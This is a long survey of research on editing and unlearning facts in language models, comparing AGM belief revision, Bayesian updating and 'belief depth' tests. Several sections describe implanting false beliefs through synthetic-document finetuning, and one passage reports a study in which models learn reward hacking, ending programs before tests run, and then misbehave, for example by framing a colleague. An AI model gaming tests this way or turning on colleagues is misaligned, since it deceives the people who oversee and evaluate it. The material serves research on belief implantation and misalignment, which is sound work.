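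Correcting a falsehood also requires deep unlearning, but it restricts what to remove. Aslam and colleagues imagine Dorian, a man whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. If the posts are the model's only source, retraining without them removes the accusation. But if the accusation also follows from the model's other beliefs, a retrained model may repeat it. At least one of those beliefs, or one of the rules, must then be false, because true premises and sound rules cannot imply a falsehood. The developer should find and remove the error, and may also have to supply the truth, whose consequences are a separate problem. A minimum cut weighted by confidence could instead remove a true belief and keep the false one, if the false one were held with more confidence.

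## The view that probability, not logic, should set the standard

Most facts make other facts more likely without implying them. Someone who learns that Wyatt was born in Lisbon should become more confident that he is a Portuguese citizen, but not certain. AGM theory cannot express this, because its agents either believe a sentence or do not. Hase and colleagues therefore take their standard from Bayesian epistemology, in which an agent holds each belief to some degree. These degrees, called credences, are probabilities between 0 and 1. When the agent learns e, it changes its credence in every sentence x by Bayes' rule:

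P′(x) = P(x ∧ e) / P(e)

A standard argument for the Bayesian rule is that agents who follow it can systematically outperform others at betting on future events. The rule appeals to testers because an agent's starting credences and new evidence determine all its later credences, whereas the AGM postulates allow seven different ways to give up the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child. A tester who can calculate the credences the rule requires can measure exactly how far an edited model departs from them.

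### Problems with the usual definition of editing

Hase and colleagues argue that the usual definition of editing does not specify what an edited model should believe. One reason is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs, as the raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple should support it, which seems absurd. The strength of that support depends on how many objects the agent thinks it has yet to see. If the apple was the last unseen object, and every raven so far was black, seeing it proves that all ravens are black. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and a tester who doesn't know a model's background beliefs can't tell a bad revision from a reasonable one.

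Starting beliefs are a bigger problem for the Bayesian standard than for AGM theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the choice of starting credences, or priors, among the questions that divide Bayesians. Someone who tests only for violations of the AGM postulates needs to know what the model believed before the edit, but not how strongly. One way around the problem is to use the model's own priors. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, asks a model for its probability estimates and uses them to calculate what the model should conclude. This tests whether the model follows Bayes' rule, but not whether its priors are sensible.

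New information can also leave several possibilities open. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country, and it is unclear what probability the model should give to each. AGM theory can represent these possibilities as worlds, arranged in nested spheres by how close they are to the agent's current beliefs. The agent moves to the closest worlds in which the new sentence is true. If the American and Canadian worlds are equally close, and closer than the rest, it believes only that both men are American or both are Canadian. A Bayesian agent has to divide its credence between the two. AGM theory is therefore better suited to this case, but it is also a weaker test, since a model that confidently picked either country could satisfy the postulates too.

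A typical edit request, such as one to move the Space Needle to London, comes with no source or supporting evidence. AGM revision takes no account of either, because its success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever it hears. Logicians have developed alternatives, such as Makinson's screened revision, in which the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. A Bayesian agent can weight a report by its source, but only if the edit names one. Even then, a language model may not use this information. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which implants false facts by training models on synthetic documents, found that the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. Consistency between the documents and direct reinforcement of the false fact mattered more.

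Other edits have consequences that nobody can work out. Developers may want to test whether a model can adopt even an absurd belief, such as that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether the Apollo missions would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. AGM theory still requires the model to accept the new sentence and avoid contradictions. But the Bayesian standard requires a probability for every other claim given that the moon is made of cheese, and a tester has no way to calculate those probabilities.

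The last of these objections applies equally to both theories. AGM and Bayesian agents both reason without limits, but an agent that worked out every consequence of everything it learned would have no time to do anything else. Hase and colleagues recommend at least comparing editing methods that use the same amount of computation, and they had not seen any earlier study do this.

Even when an edit is clear, the right answers can be hard to label. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Experts may disagree about how likely the model should then think it is that the species is venomous, and averaging their answers can misrepresent them all. If half say 10 percent and half say 90 percent, the average is 50 percent, which none of them believes. Existing data sets also contain claims with no single right answer, such as "Los Angeles is known for its food", which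 one data set labels as false. Most evaluations replace true answers with false ones, although developers usually want to correct errors. Earlier research found that correcting errors is harder.

### An artificial world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues avoided these difficulties by inventing a world in which they could calculate the probabilities. They took names and relations from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and generated a training text of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts. The ten relations form five pairs, in which an upstream property makes certain downstream properties more likely. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. The text states each fact ten times, with some errors, but gives the main answer at least six times. Other sentences label a claim true or false, or combine claims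 with "and", "or" and "not". They trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and it memorized more than 90 percent of the facts.

The Bayesian agent learns from the same text by counting. For each subject and relation, it starts with a count of 1 for every possible answer, which statisticians call a uniform Dirichlet prior, and adds 1 whenever a sentence gives that answer. The probability of an answer is its share of the total count. If nₒ is the number of sentences that give the answer o for subject s and relation r, then

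P(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / Σ (1 + nⱼ), where the sum runs over all possible answers j

To find the probability of a downstream property d, the agent considers every upstream property u that the subject might have:

P(d | s) = Σ P(d | u) · P(u | s), where the sum runs over all u

It estimates P(d | u) from everyone in the text, for example by counting the occupations of people who attended each school.

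Suppose there are only two schools, one for architecture and one for law. Eight sentences place Arthur Green at the architecture school and two place him at the law school. The agent's credences are then (1 + 8)/12 = 0.75 for architecture and (1 + 2)/12 = 0.25 for law. If 80 percent of the architecture school's students and 10 percent of the law school's become architects, the probability that Arthur is an architect is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625.

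A developer now edits in the claim that Arthur studied law. The agent treats the edit as 168 new sentences, just enough to raise the probability of the new answer to 0.95, since (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95. If the occupation rates stay the same, the probability that Arthur is an architect falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. An edited model that named the law school but still gave "architect" a probability of 0.625 would be wrong by 0.49.

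### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights instead of changing them all. They limited each correction to rank one, the product of one column and one row of numbers, which made the method very similar to ROME. Each edit took 40 training steps. In the table, accuracy is how often the model's answer matched the Bayesian agent's, and error is the average difference between their probabilities.

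| Question | Accuracy before and after the edit | Error before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 96% → 100% | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| A related fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| The same, only for edits that should change the related fact | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 92% → 91% | 0.24 → 0.23 |

The edits worked on the prompt and did little damage elsewhere, but the model almost never drew the likely consequences. In one case, the researchers edited the model to say that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. In this invented world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make the change.

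The model didn't consistently accept the edited fact itself either. It learned to complete the sentence about San Salvador University but not to call the completed sentence true. The probability the model gives to an answer should equal the probability it gives to "true" after a sentence stating that answer, but the average gap between the two was 0.40 before editing and 0.52 afterwards. The gap grew more, from 0.33 to 0.54, when the edits corrected facts that the model had failed to learn.

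Editing hardly changed the errors on sentences with "not", "and" and "or", so these errors reflect the original model more than the editing. The tests for "and" and "or" assume the two claims are independent, which is reasonable for randomly chosen claims but is not a law of probability.

The 1 percent figure depends on a debatable assumption. The formula for downstream properties leaves out how often the text has stated this particular person's occupation. A reader who had seen several statements that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe them after learning that she attended a different school. In AGM terms, the model may hold her occupation in its belief base as a separate fact, while the Bayesian agent only derives it. The result shows that the model did not connect her school and her occupation as the Bayesian agent did, but it does not show that every rational agent would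 have changed its mind. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible, such as one that must learn which relations depend on which.

They also warn that their model was small and lacked some basic logical abilities, so a larger one might do better. The experiment dates from 2024, and its model was tiny even then. The experiment shows how to test an edit against exact probabilities, but its scores are weak evidence about current models.

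### Evidence from larger models

Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment on a much larger model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tested similar edits on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, but its questions have definite answers and do not test probabilities.

Other studies give models new evidence in a prompt without changing their weights. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was 0.906, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). These results support the caveat about size.

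Newer models still fall short of the standard. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities modern reasoning models state within one conversation generally obey the basic laws of probability, unlike the small model's. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities diverged substantially from an ideal Bayesian's after only a few experimental results. Letting them reason narrowed the gap. A tester should therefore specify whether an edited model may reason before it answers.

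Bayes' rule also requires that the order of the evidence not matter. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether models respond more strongly to a finding that comes first, and whether their response to two findings together matches their separate responses combined. When one version of the model Qwen3 answered without extended reasoning, its response to two findings together differed from its combined separate responses by 7.5 decibans, or a factor of nearly six in the odds. Further training reduced the discrepancy.

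Hase and colleagues doubt that a few training steps on one prompt could make a model revise its beliefs rationally, since nothing in its original training required it to learn how. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn something like this for a narrow task. Its models, which have seven to nine billion parameters, recommend flights by inferring a user's preferences from earlier choices. In the main experiment, a model trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with it 84 percent of the time on new cases, compared with 69 percent for a model trained on the users' actual choices. Before training, agreement was close to the one in three expected by chance. The researchers could also decode approximate Bayesian credences from the internal states of both trained models,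 more accurately in the one trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations. Inserting different starting credences into that model changed its recommendations to some extent. However, the models learned to update during a conversation, which is different from revising a fact stored in the weights.

Measuring credences is harder in a chatbot than in the artificial world. A chatbot's 80 percent credence in an answer can appear as a probability of 0.8 on that answer, or as a probability near 1 on the words "I am 80% sure." An edit may change one without changing the other, and researchers don't know which better reflects what the model has learned.

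### Can a Bayesian agent give up a belief?

A defender of AGM theory can reply that Bayes' rule has no operation for removing a belief. If P(x) = 1, then P(x ∧ e) = P(e) for any e, so P′(x), the probability of x after learning e, is still 1. If P(e) = 0, the rule requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. Learning e also makes P′(e) = 1, so the agent can never give e up. *Bayesian defeat of certainties* (Rescorla 2024) gives the example of a scientist who becomes certain of an experimental result and later learns that her assistant misreported it. AGM theory handles such cases with contraction, the operation that unlearning resembles.

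Many Bayesians respond that an agent should rarely be certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for changes that stop short of certainty:

P′(x) = Σ P(x | eᵢ) · P′(eᵢ), where exactly one of the eᵢ is true

Suppose an agent's credence that Xavier is Wyatt's father falls from 0.95 to 0.5. If the probability that Wyatt is Camila's child is 0.9 when Xavier is his father and 0.1 otherwise, the agent's credence that Wyatt is Camila's child falls from 0.86 to 0.5. Jeffrey's rule determines how the agent's other credences change, but someone still has to decide that the first credence should fall to 0.5 rather than, say, 0.2.

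The agent in the artificial world never becomes certain either, but each change of mind makes the next one harder. To reverse the edit about Arthur and raise the probability of the architecture school to 0.95, it would need 3,240 new sentences, about 19 times as many as the first edit took. A further reversal would need 19 times as many as that, whereas an AGM agent needs one sentence each time. Hase and colleagues reset their agent after every test, so they did not encounter this problem.

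A developer could instead delete the evidence. Without the eight sentences about the architecture school, the agent's credences become 1/4 for architecture and 3/4 for law. This is exactly what a retrained agent would believe, so it satisfies the strict definition of unlearning. But the agent now favours the law school because of two sentences that the deleted ones had outweighed, and contraction must not add beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested similarly that an agent could keep a record of its evidence and delete items from it. Rescorla objects that this does not explain what prompts the deletion. His own theory lets an agent lose a certainty by learning something to which it had given a probability of zero. He admits that it cannot handle the case of a scientist who learns only that her assistant is a pathological liar. The reader who discovers that her book about Cleopatra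 is a novel is in the same position, since she loses her source and gets nothing in its place.

Some logicians have tried to define contraction for probabilities directly. Ramer, Nayak and Ramachandran (2012), in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction*, call the subject "much neglected" because it is difficult to reverse Bayes' rule reasonably. They show that one earlier solution, based on making the result as uninformative as possible, is a probabilistic version of full meet contraction, the most drastic kind. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation*, start from a probabilistic form of the Harper identity. To give up h, the agent mixes its old credences P with P∗¬h, the credences it would have after accepting ¬h:

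P÷h = (1 − a) · P + a · (P∗¬h)

For any a strictly between 0 and 1, the agent ends up certain of exactly the propositions that have probability 1 in both P and P∗¬h, as the original Harper identity requires. But if the agent was certain of h, its new credence in h is 1 − a, and the right value of a is an open question. Bayesian theory therefore provides no exact target for this kind of unlearning.

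In that case the agent also needs another way to calculate P∗¬h, since Bayes' rule would divide by zero. *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging* (Rens and Meyer, 2018) discusses the philosopher David Lewis's method, which moves the probability of each possible world to the closest world where the new sentence is true. An agent that was certain of both q and r and then learns ¬q can move all its probability to the world where q is false and r is still true. The method requires a measure of closeness between worlds, which logic does not supply.

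The AGM postulates require no prior, but an AGM agent still needs a selection function, which can play much the same role. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) proves that a suitable probability distribution over possible worlds can represent every AGM contraction. For revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Hansson that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. If an agent fully believes whatever has a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less, and changes its credences by Jeffrey's rule, its full beliefs change exactly as AGM theory allows, provided the new information is consistent. Such an agent can also lose a full belief, because the belief's probability can be infinitesimally below 1 and so can still fall.

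The two theories are therefore compatible, but a tester who uses the Bayesian one must choose a suitable prior. An edited model that firmly asserts both the old and the new answer violates the consistency postulate whatever its prior was. If the model's probabilities differ from a Bayesian agent's, that is evidence of a bad edit only if the agent started from a prior that the model should share.

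## The view that belief is a matter of depth, shown in use, under challenge and inside the model

AGM theory and Bayesian theory both compare an edited model with an ideal agent. Another approach compares an implanted fact with facts that the same model learned in ordinary training. *Believe It or Not*, by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, uses the term belief depth for the degree to which the implanted fact behaves like those other facts. A model that holds a fact deeply uses it in tasks that do not mention it, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge. This approach needs no prior or selection function, because the model's own knowledge is the standard.

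### Three measures of depth

Suppose a developer has trained a model to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To measure generality, the tester sets tasks in which the temperature matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety rules for a commercial bakery, or making a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from a chain of guesses. The estimate might be of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

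The tester measures robustness by challenging the belief. The tester may tell the model that it has just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or ask it to find the errors in a text that asserts the implanted fact. In the adversarial debate, a second model argues against the fact over four turns.

The third measure uses a linear probe. As the model processes a statement, the tester records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, a. The probe computes w·a + b and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. The researchers fitted w and b on 200 simple questions about topics such as companies and plants, with correct and incorrect answers. They then applied the probe to pairs of statements, one asserting the implanted fact and the other the original. An edit passed only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the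 original as false.

### The facts and the editing methods

The main experiments implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fell into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
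| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. | Reports of what really happened |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. | Nothing about the event |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. This avoids some of the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues found in ordinary edit requests, such as whether a year would still have the same length under an inverse-cube law. But the descriptions also included some of the fact's implications, so a model could learn those directly instead of working them out.

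The researchers compared three methods. The first, prompting, puts the false fact in the model's standing instructions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive versions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.

The second, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and MEMIT. It adds a change Δ to a layer's weights so that a subject leads to a new object. To protect the model's other knowledge, it requires that ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the layer's activity on 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Because AlphaEdit needs short, simple claims, the researchers split each description into single sentences.

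The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the false fact as established. A language model wrote 40,000 of these for each fact, about 20 million tokens, for roughly $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts because the finetuned model otherwise tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

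### How deep the edits went

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both made the model use most of the false facts in related tasks, although egregious facts had less influence on practical tasks such as writing code. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked how much tuition certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance bring in, the model trained on documents cited the invented effect as a reason for demand and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit model did not mention the effect and estimated $23.4 million.

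When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on related tasks. The usual paraphrase test could therefore fail to distinguish a shallow edit from a deep one.

Only the beliefs implanted with synthetic documents held up well under challenge, and even among these the egregiously false ones were fragile. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, kept its implanted beliefs about as often after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after a few. It switched between the false belief and the true one partway through its reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. Larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

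The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false fact predicted fairly well whether the documents would implant it, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. This resembles epistemic entrenchment. A tester can use the probability to estimate how hard a belief will be to replace, but not which other beliefs the model will give up with it.

### Whether the original belief survives

Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment. The prompted model at first said the amendment had passed by 52 percent to 48. The researchers then told the model that this answer came from another model with false beliefs, and it replied that 59 percent had voted against the amendment. That figure was not in the false description, and prompting does not change the weights, so the model had never lost the original fact. The model trained on documents raised a muddled objection about a related abortion ban but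 still said the amendment had passed.

That answer shows only that this challenge failed to bring out the truth, which the second model may not have lost. The standard probe detects what a model treats as true in a particular context, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether the old belief would return in another. After training on documents, the probe classified most of the original facts as false, but it did the same for prompted models, whose weights still encoded those facts.

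In a stricter test, researchers looked for any linear feature that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained an "adversarial" probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. For models trained on synthetic documents, the probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, so that it could also use traces of the synthetic text, it detected more of the facts from before the cutoff but still largely missed two.

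The facts dated after the training cutoff are weak evidence about whether edited models give up beliefs. They contradict nothing in the training data, so in AGM terms, adding them is closer to expansion than to revision. Even the unedited model often favoured the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. The facts from before the cutoff had to replace something the model had learned, but there were only five of them.

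Detection by a probe also does not prove that the old belief survived. An analysis of one adversarial probe found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something seems. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected their style. Conversely, a linear probe of one layer may miss a fact that is stored elsewhere in the network or in a form that no linear probe can find.

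### The model with two laws of gravity

One model trained on synthetic documents used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Let g be the inverse-cube law. If the model believes both g and ¬g, it violates the consistency postulate. Like a superficially edited model, it then resembles an inconsistent belief base that contains both laws, and the prompt determines which law the model uses. On this reading, the edit added a belief without removing the old one.

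But a more charitable reading is that a request to find what is false in a text is itself information. If the agent takes the request to mean ¬g, accepting it reverses the edit, so by the Darwiche–Pearl postulate DP2 a rational agent should return to its original beliefs, including the inverse-square law. So when an old belief returns under challenge, that does not show that the agent never gave it up.

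A tester could distinguish these readings by giving the model another physics problem later in the same conversation. A model that had revised its beliefs should use the inverse-square law. If it went back to the inverse-cube law, that would be strong evidence that it believed both laws. The tester should also ask the model to criticise a text that states the correct law, to check whether it rejects whatever it is asked to criticise.

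### Depth compared with the postulates

Generality is the measure closest to closure, but it requires the model to draw only some consequences, and these need not follow with certainty. *What happens when you train models on false facts* uses a similar idea. For each of three implanted facts, it tests 20 "downstream beliefs" that the fact should make more likely. A model can do well on such tests without believing everything its beliefs imply.

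No postulate corresponds to robustness, and robustness can conflict with the success postulate, because an agent that accepted its opponent's every claim would lose every debate. In one experiment, models trained on synthetic documents became much less likely to assert the implanted fact after a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This doesn't necessarily mean the belief was shallow, because a false account swayed unedited models about as easily. A model that ignored all such evidence would score higher for depth but would be less rational.

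When the researchers confronted the trained models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted one, the models often replied vaguely that both could be true. The consistency postulate requires an agent to give something up here, but under the depth test the answer counts in the model's favour if it still supports the implanted fact. The probes also test how a model stores its beliefs, which the AGM postulates do not restrict.

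Depth comes in degrees, so it describes belief better than AGM theory does when a model asserts a fact in 70 percent of its answers. But no score shows when the model has abandoned the original belief. The measures can also disagree, as they did for prompted models, which used the false facts and passed the standard probe but often abandoned those facts when challenged.

The tests are also poorly suited to unlearning, because they always compare two rival facts. In most of them, another language model judges whether each answer fits the implanted fact or the original, and the researchers discard ambiguous answers. On questions about causal implications, the judge usually counts an answer that doesn't mention the false fact as belief in the true one. A model that had contracted its beliefs would accept neither fact, so its answers would either be discarded or count as belief in the original.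 Something similar happened in the Kansas debate, where the prompted model eventually called its own account "problematic" but did not say that the amendment had failed. To test unlearning, researchers would need to give the judge a third verdict for such answers, and they would need a model that had never learned the fact to show how often to expect that verdict.

### Criticisms and later studies

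*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that checking an implanted belief is as hard as checking any other belief a model holds. The model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. *Believe It or Not* partly addresses the worry about role-play. The researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the false facts were true, then set tasks in which a false answer would do real harm. On subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, it dropped the pretence much more often than the models trained on documents dropped their beliefs. Simple role-play is therefore an unlikely explanation for the trained models' apparent belief in those facts.

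An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, makes the second worry harder to dismiss. To make one model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, they trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tag. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

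On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model did almost as well as models trained on documents about the single fact being tested, except when the fact was dated after the cutoff. It did worse when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's internal states into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared in the original model when the tag contained a false fact, but the trained model processed the false fact much as it did a true one.

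This training had not overwritten the original versions of the test facts. The researchers also trained the model to behave normally when the tag was empty, so removing the false fact should bring the original back. A model can therefore do well on tests of use, and show no internal sign of disbelief, even though changing the prompt can restore the old belief. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, raised its scores but made them less trustworthy, because it optimized the behaviour that the tests measure.

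The study also found that models trained with the original method on documents about a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. None of the three measures of depth would detect this damage.

The accuracy of these measures matters beyond editing because safety researchers now widely use synthetic documents to build deliberately flawed models for study, according to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests of its code can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by framing a colleague. Telling a model during training that the cheating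 is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior, so they tried to implant the belief that it is acceptable before that training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents.

The resulting Llama 3.3 70B model expressed the belief in direct questions, related tasks and debates. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a second experiment, the documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one.

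In AGM terms, the documents produced an expansion when the developer needed a revision, because the old link between cheating and misbehaviour survived even though the model's answers suggested otherwise. The experiment is a more demanding test than asking the model questions, but it concerns an attitude to cheating, which is partly a value and not a plain fact. The documents may also have strengthened the old link, as the researchers suspect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a belief can pass the behavioural tests of depth without controlling later learning, but weaker evidence that a model taught a false election result still believes the true one.

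## The view that a language model has no belief set to revise

AGM theory, Bayesian theory and the tests of belief depth all assume that an edit changes what a model believes, but some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. If they are right, the model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity in physics problems, but rejected the law when researchers asked it to criticise a text, may have had no beliefs about gravity at all. An edited model could then contradict itself without being irrational, just as a library can hold two books that disagree.

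### Many authors and no single view

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on many people's writing represents those people's beliefs and has none of its own. He illustrates this with an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions from a single author, and trained a small network on them without labelling the authors.

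Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type articles 89 percent of the time.

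No useful belief set describes this network as a whole. The articles it writes contradict one another, so a belief set that included everything it asserts would contain every sentence in the language. A tester could apply the postulates to one simulated author at a time, but an edit request such as "The Space Needle is in London" does not specify whose beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues suggest that this may be why some edits fail in new contexts, where the text may lead the model to simulate a different author.

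Andreas was writing about models trained only to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Hase and colleagues think this training pushes a model towards a somewhat coherent view of the world, but nobody knows how far.

### A store of text

Other sceptics compare language models to libraries or databases. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) defends the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that these models are cultural technologies, which pass on what people have written. Hase and colleagues note that a database does not itself aim to be true or consistent, so if two entries conflict, the fault lies with the people who built it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the library view up to a point.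 They argue that it fails when a model coins a new name for a new thing, because the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier texts.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because training consists of predicting tokens, any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. If so, an edit about Wyatt's father changes at most a belief about which word tends to follow "Wyatt's father is".

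Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model may likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, including theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it or by sharing its structure.

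### No procedure for revising beliefs

If a model does have coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should correspond to a rational revision of them, but Hase and colleagues doubt that a few training steps would find it. The text used in ordinary training and the human ratings used in RLHF are both static, so neither teaches the model to revise its beliefs. An edit only trains the model further on next-word prediction.

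They also mention some evidence against this view. During fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from data that helps them predict later data, as if they trusted reliable sources more. But in the experiments on belief depth, a source's apparent credibility made little difference, so any such ability seems limited.

This objection gives a reason to expect edited models to violate the AGM postulates, but not to stop testing for violations. The postulates compare an agent's beliefs before and after a change and place no condition on the process in between, so a crude procedure that happened to produce the right beliefs would satisfy them.

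### The case against editing facts in weights

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, conclude that editing weights is the wrong way to keep a model's facts correct, however well any one method performs. Wikidata listed over 107 million notable items when they wrote, and facts change faster than developers could edit them. Choosing which facts to correct introduces bias. Edits also dislodge obscure facts more easily, and testers are less likely to check those facts. Replacing one answer with another does not help when the question has a false premise. For example, a model asked which government agency faked the moon landing should challenge the question rather than name a different agency.

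Pinter and Elhadad propose keeping facts in an external store that the model consults, so that correcting a fact means updating a database. They accept weight editing as a tool for studying how models work. Simple retrieval was later found to outperform methods that alter the weights, which supports their advice, although they admit that retrieval has problems too. In one test, GPT-3 often repeated outdated information from its weights even when the prompt contained newer information.

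Their argument about consequences also applies to databases. They cite proofs about symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly, showing that updating everything a changed fact affects can be computationally intractable. Moving facts out of the weights makes each fact easy to change, but someone still has to work out which other facts should change with it.

### When norms of coherence apply

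Another reply is that the sceptics are right about some models and wrong about others. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish irrational systems, which violate norms that apply to them, from arational systems, to which the norms do not apply. They grant that a model's internal states can represent the world and then argue as follows:

1. A belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective.
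2. The standard for an internal state depends on its function, which is what it is supposed to do and not what it happens to do.
3. If a model has learned only to predict text, its internal states have the function of modelling that text. The text contains falsehoods and contradictions, so states that reproduce them work as they should. Such a model generally has no beliefs and is arational.
4. Further training can add the aim of truth. Developers can fine-tune the model for truthfulness or train it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough.
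5. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true. A model that aims at truth but believes both must therefore fall short of its own standard, so the norm of consistency applies to it.

A similar argument covers degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" If as(p) is the probability that the model assents in any wording, and ds(p) is the probability that it dissents, then

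cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Evasive answers do not affect a model's Brier score, which measures the inaccuracy of its credences. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. Suppose that a model's credence is 0.6 both in "Xavier is Wyatt's father" and in its negation. Its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whoever the father is. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 either way, which is better. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, some other credences are more accurate whatever the facts are. A model that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to obey those laws.

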